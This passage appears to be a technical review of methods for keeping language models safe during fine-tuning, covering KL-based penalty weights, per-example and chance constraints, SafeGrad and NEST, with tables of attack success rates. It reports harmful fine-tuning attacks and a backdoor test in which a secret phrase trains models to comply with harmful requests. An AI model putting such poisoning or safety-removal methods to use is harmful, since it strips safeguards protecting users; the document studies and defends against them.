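$$G_{task}\;\le\;\lambda\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{both}}S(p)\,D_{KL}\big(\mu_{safe}(p)\,\|\,\mu_{task}(p)\big)$$

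The sum runs over prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. S(p) is the share of the safety data with prompt p, and $\mu_{safe}(p)$ and $\mu_{task}(p)$ are the distributions of responses to p in the two datasets. If λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the divergence is 2 on each of them, safety can raise the task loss by at most 0.1.

A second bound covers the loss on safe responses. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and the rest depends on how closely the available safety data resembles the data that originally made the model safe. Raising λ from 1 to 10 therefore divides the first part of the safety bound by ten and multiplies the task bound by ten. These are upper limits, so the real trade-off may be milder.

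The proofs assume that training finds the exact minimum and that log-probabilities are bounded. As printed, the second assumption only bounds them from above, which is true of any log-probability. The proof of the safety bound also needs a limit from below, so that no response has a probability close to zero. The analysis also assumes that the model can represent the response distributions in both datasets, but the task bound needs a single set of weights that gives the task's responses to task prompts and safe responses to all others.

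That last assumption limits how well the theory applies to real models, because over-refusal shows that training on one prompt also affects others. The theory excludes this effect, so if the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and safety involves no trade-off at any λ.

The bound doesn't cover TA-SFT, which penalises harmful responses instead of rewarding safe ones, but the first step of the proof still applies. At the exact minimum, the SFT loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most λ times the amount by which the penalty has fallen. This limit is finite for the distance penalty, but the gradient ascent penalty can fall indefinitely, so the proof step gives no guarantee for it.

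Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. Keeping the "safety" behaviour involved the smallest trade-off when the task was editing code, whose prompts were the least similar to the safety prompts. This fits the theory, but the safety data was Orca, a general instruction dataset, and the researchers measured losses, not harmful answers, so the experiments test how well a model retains what it learned from one dataset while it trains on another.

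### Weights that follow a live estimate of harm

A fixed λ applies the same pressure to risky and harmless training data. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the weight during training instead. They start from a model that is already fairly safe and fine-tune it on data that may be harmful. At step t the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=(1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT}+\beta_t\,D_{KL}(Q_\theta\,\|\,Q_{ref}),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{min}+(\beta_{max}-\beta_{min})\,s_t$$

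where $Q_{ref}$ is the original model and $s_t$ is an estimate of harm between 0 and 1. When the estimate is high, the KL term holds the model close to its original behaviour. When it is low, the model mostly learns the task. One version gets $s_t$ from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representation of the prompt before any answer exists. The other asks a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, to score the generated answers.

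Goel and colleagues trained five models for 20 passes on 300 harmful pairs. Plain SFT raised the attack success rate to about 97% on all of them. A method with a fixed constraint kept it between 4.3% and 14.0%, and the adaptive weights kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%.

This test provides little evidence about adaptation, though, because all the training data was harmful. The estimate should have stayed high, keeping the weight close to its maximum throughout. A fixed weight at that maximum might have done as well.

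Their backdoor test is more informative because half of its 300 pairs taught the model to refuse harmful requests, while the other half taught it to comply when a secret phrase was present. With the phrase, Llama 3.1 8B complied 91.7% of the time after plain SFT, 21.0% with the fixed constraint and 3.7% with adaptive weights.

Adaptive weights had a drawback in the same test. Without the phrase, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 17.0% of harmful requests before training, 3.3% after plain SFT, which had taught it the refusals, and 12.3% after training with adaptive weights. This is probably because a harmful prompt raises the estimate even when the response in the data is a refusal, so the KL term makes it harder for the model to learn to refuse. The method preserves whatever safety the original model has. The base models in TA-SFT have very little, so a developer using TA-SFT would need a different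 rule, such as raising λ whenever a classifier flags more of the model's current answers.

### How a good average can hide failures

A penalty weight that changes over time still applies to a loss averaged over prompts, and that average can look acceptable while some prompts get much worse. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a safe model and measures how much the loss on the safe response rises for each of 100 harmful prompts. A rise of 1.8 makes that response about six times less likely.

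| | Change on each prompt | Average change | Prompts with a rise above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 100 rise by 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Copy B | 90 fall by 0.2, 10 rise by 1.8 | 0 | 10 |

Copy B has become much less likely to give the safe response to one in ten harmful prompts, and an attacker only needs to find one of those. It still has the better average, which shows no loss of safety, because small gains on prompts that were already safe cancel out the failures.

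### A constraint on every example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the average with a separate requirement for each prompt. Their safety experiment began with a Llama 7B model already fine-tuned on Alpaca data, whereas TA-SFT starts from a base model. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\;D_{KL}(Q_\theta\,\|\,Q_{ref})\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid p)\ge\varepsilon_U,\quad Q_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid p')\le\varepsilon_H$$

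for every harmful prompt p and every ordinary prompt p′. The KL divergence, averaged over ordinary data, keeps the model close to its helpful but unsafe starting point. The second constraint guards directly against over-refusal, at least on the ordinary prompts in the data.

Each example n has its own weight. If $v_n$ is the amount by which the model violates the constraint on that example (negative when there is room to spare), the weight on its gradient is

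$$w_n=\max(0,\;\lambda_n+2a\,v_n)$$

where a is a fixed positive number. In the simplest version of the method, $w_n$ then becomes the new $\lambda_n$. With a at 0.5, an example that stays 0.2 short of its threshold for three rounds has weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An example that meets its constraint from the start keeps a weight of zero. Pressure therefore builds up on the stubborn prompts, where a fixed λ would keep pushing on easy ones too.

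Hounie and colleagues compared this with a fixed penalty weight and with a constraint on the average. The table gives the mean constraint value among the worst 5% of test examples, and the drift from the starting model. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Worst 5% of examples | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Constraint on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Constraint on every example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

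The model with a constraint on every example did better on the hardest prompts and changed less overall. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, raising the fixed weight λ reduced moderate violations but barely reduced the largest ones. Raising λ is therefore not a reliable way to fix rare failures.

A classifier rated 96% of this model's answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts harmless, compared with 71% for a fixed weight of 5. The model also refused every held-out harmful prompt from BeaverTails, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5%. The other methods' win rates fell by 9% at the same refusal rate.

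The method needs safety data, and the experiment used 12,000 examples from BeaverTails. Some constraints may be impossible to meet because of mislabelled or unusual prompts, so Hounie and colleagues let training loosen individual thresholds, subject to a penalty. When this penalty was lower, the drift fell from 0.2 to 0.087, but the share of harmless answers also fell, from 96% to 60%.

Per-example weights don't depend on refusals. A developer could instead require the model's average distance from each recorded harmful response to exceed a threshold, and increase λ only for the responses that fall short. Keeping a separate λ for each of 100 examples would be trivial. This method might also replace part of the search for λ, although the developer would still have to choose the threshold.

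### A limit on the share of prompts that get worse

A developer may be willing to accept a few failures if their number is limited. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, set such a limit for a model that has already had safety training. Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in the loss on safe response i since fine-tuning began. They minimise the SFT loss subject to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

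The left side is the share of safety examples that have worsened by more than τ. They set τ to 0.1 and α to 0.05, so at most 5% of the examples may worsen by more than 0.1. Copy A in the example above would pass and copy B would fail.

Counting gives no gradient to train on, so they replace each count with a ramp, $\max(0,\,1+b(\Delta_i-\tau))$, which is never smaller than the count. With their setting of b = 10, something happens that the paper doesn't mention. The ramp simplifies to $\max(0,\,10\Delta_i)$, and the constraint becomes

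$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\Delta_i)\le0.005$$

This is a limit on an average, but gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others. It is much stricter than the stated goal, since even copy A, with an average rise of 0.05, would exceed the limit by a factor of ten. Every example that has worsened at all gets equal weight, so the method as tested doesn't concentrate on the worst cases.

The method computes its own λ at every step. Write $g$ for the left side of the ramp constraint minus its limit, so that a positive $g$ means a violation. The update moves the weights in the direction

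$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{SFT}-\lambda^*\nabla g,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{SFT}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

λ* is zero if the ordinary SFT step would keep the constraint satisfied, and otherwise just large enough to correct the step. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit, the SFT step points in the direction (1, 1), and $\nabla g$ is (1, 0). Then λ* is 1 and the corrected step is (0, 1), which still makes progress on the task. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so each step is meant to remove the whole violation. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

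They compared the method with SafeGrad, a 2025 defence that uses KL divergence to match the model's outputs to those of the safety-trained original. SafeGrad looks for conflicts between the task gradient and the gradient of this KL term. Gradient surgery of this kind usually subtracts the conflicting part:

$$g_{task}\;\leftarrow\;g_{task}-\frac{g_{task}\cdot g_{KL}}{\|g_{KL}\|^2}\,g_{KL}\qquad\text{if }g_{task}\cdot g_{KL}<0$$

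The KL penalty offers no protection at the start, because the model is still identical to the original, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. It can start correcting the model only after the model has drifted.

In the main experiments, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table shows the share of answers to 700 harmful prompts that a classifier flagged, followed by accuracy on the task, GSM8K's school maths problems.

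| Training | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model | 43.0%, 28.0% | 43.4%, 38.0% | 55.3%, 18.5% |
| After safety training | 35.0%, 17.0% | 54.6%, 25.0% | 78.6%, 17.5% |
| Then plain SFT | 63.7%, 63.3% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 89.4%, 35.5% |
| Then SafeGrad | 49.5%, 54.2% | 61.3%, 31.7% | 82.4%, 35.8% |
| Then chance constraint | 36.0%, 26.7% | 54.8%, 32.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

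The chance constraint kept harm within about one point of its level after safety training. On the smaller Qwen model, however, task accuracy reached only 26.7% with the constraint, compared with 54.2% with SafeGrad, which allowed more harm.

However, the constraint preserved a poor level of safety. The "safety training" consisted of SFT on 5,000 BeaverTails pairs marked as safe, and it made two of the three models more harmful. On Llama, the flagged share rose from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the chance constraint then held it near that level. How well a relative constraint works depends on its starting point and the safety examples that define it.

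### Whether safety survives further fine-tuning

Adaptive weights, SafeGrad and the chance constraint all work during the later fine-tuning, so they help only if whoever does that fine-tuning uses them. Many developers who download a model will just run SFT. The safety of their fine-tuned model then depends on how firmly the first round of training established safe behaviour.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models learn and lose stock refusals easily. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information", while its responses to safe instructions were far more varied. The researchers then trained models to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, which suggests that learning a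 stock refusal is much like memorising any string.

They also measured the gradient that each kind of response produces at the model's output layer. For the same four harmful prompts, the gradient norm was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for responses written for each prompt. The model already assigned fairly high probability to the prompt-specific responses, so it had to change less to produce them. The researchers acknowledge that this measurement can't separate the effect of likelihood from that of response length or relevance to the prompt.

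Their remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with responses, written by an instruction-tuned model, that explain why each request is harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, right after safety training and again after further SFT.

| Safety data | Hard refusals, before and after | NEST, before and after |
|---|---|---|
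| Do Not Answer (Qwen2.5 7B) | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SorryBench (Mistral 7B) | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST models were safer both before and after further training in all three comparisons. The evidence that they lost less safety during that training is weaker. On Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST and by about 26 with hard refusals, so NEST's better final result came entirely from a better start. The rises were almost equal on Mistral, and NEST's rise was clearly smaller only with the BeaverTails data. After further training, every model gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

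Zhang and colleagues propose the original model's perplexity on the trained model's safe responses as a warning sign, with higher perplexity predicting faster loss of safety. One exception was a variant on Qwen, which had a perplexity of 2.33, slightly below NEST's 2.52, yet gave harmful answers 73.8% of the time after further training.

TA-SFT's effects may survive later fine-tuning better because the model has no stock refusals to memorise. The penalty shifts probability towards responses that the model already found fairly likely, and Zhang and colleagues' account suggests that such responses should last longer. But further SFT on ordinary instructions could also bring back the old answers, because it rewards compliance, as the original Alpaca training did, and the loss no longer includes a penalty to discourage them.

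Lu and colleagues evaluated their models during and after TA-SFT, but they don't report testing the earth mover's distance penalty after another round of fine-tuning. A simple test would be to take the models trained with the distance penalty, with NLCL and with safe responses, continue plain SFT on new harmless data, and then repeat the 518 harmful prompts. The models trained on 100 examples would be especially worth including, since their safety depends on so few texts with such high weights.
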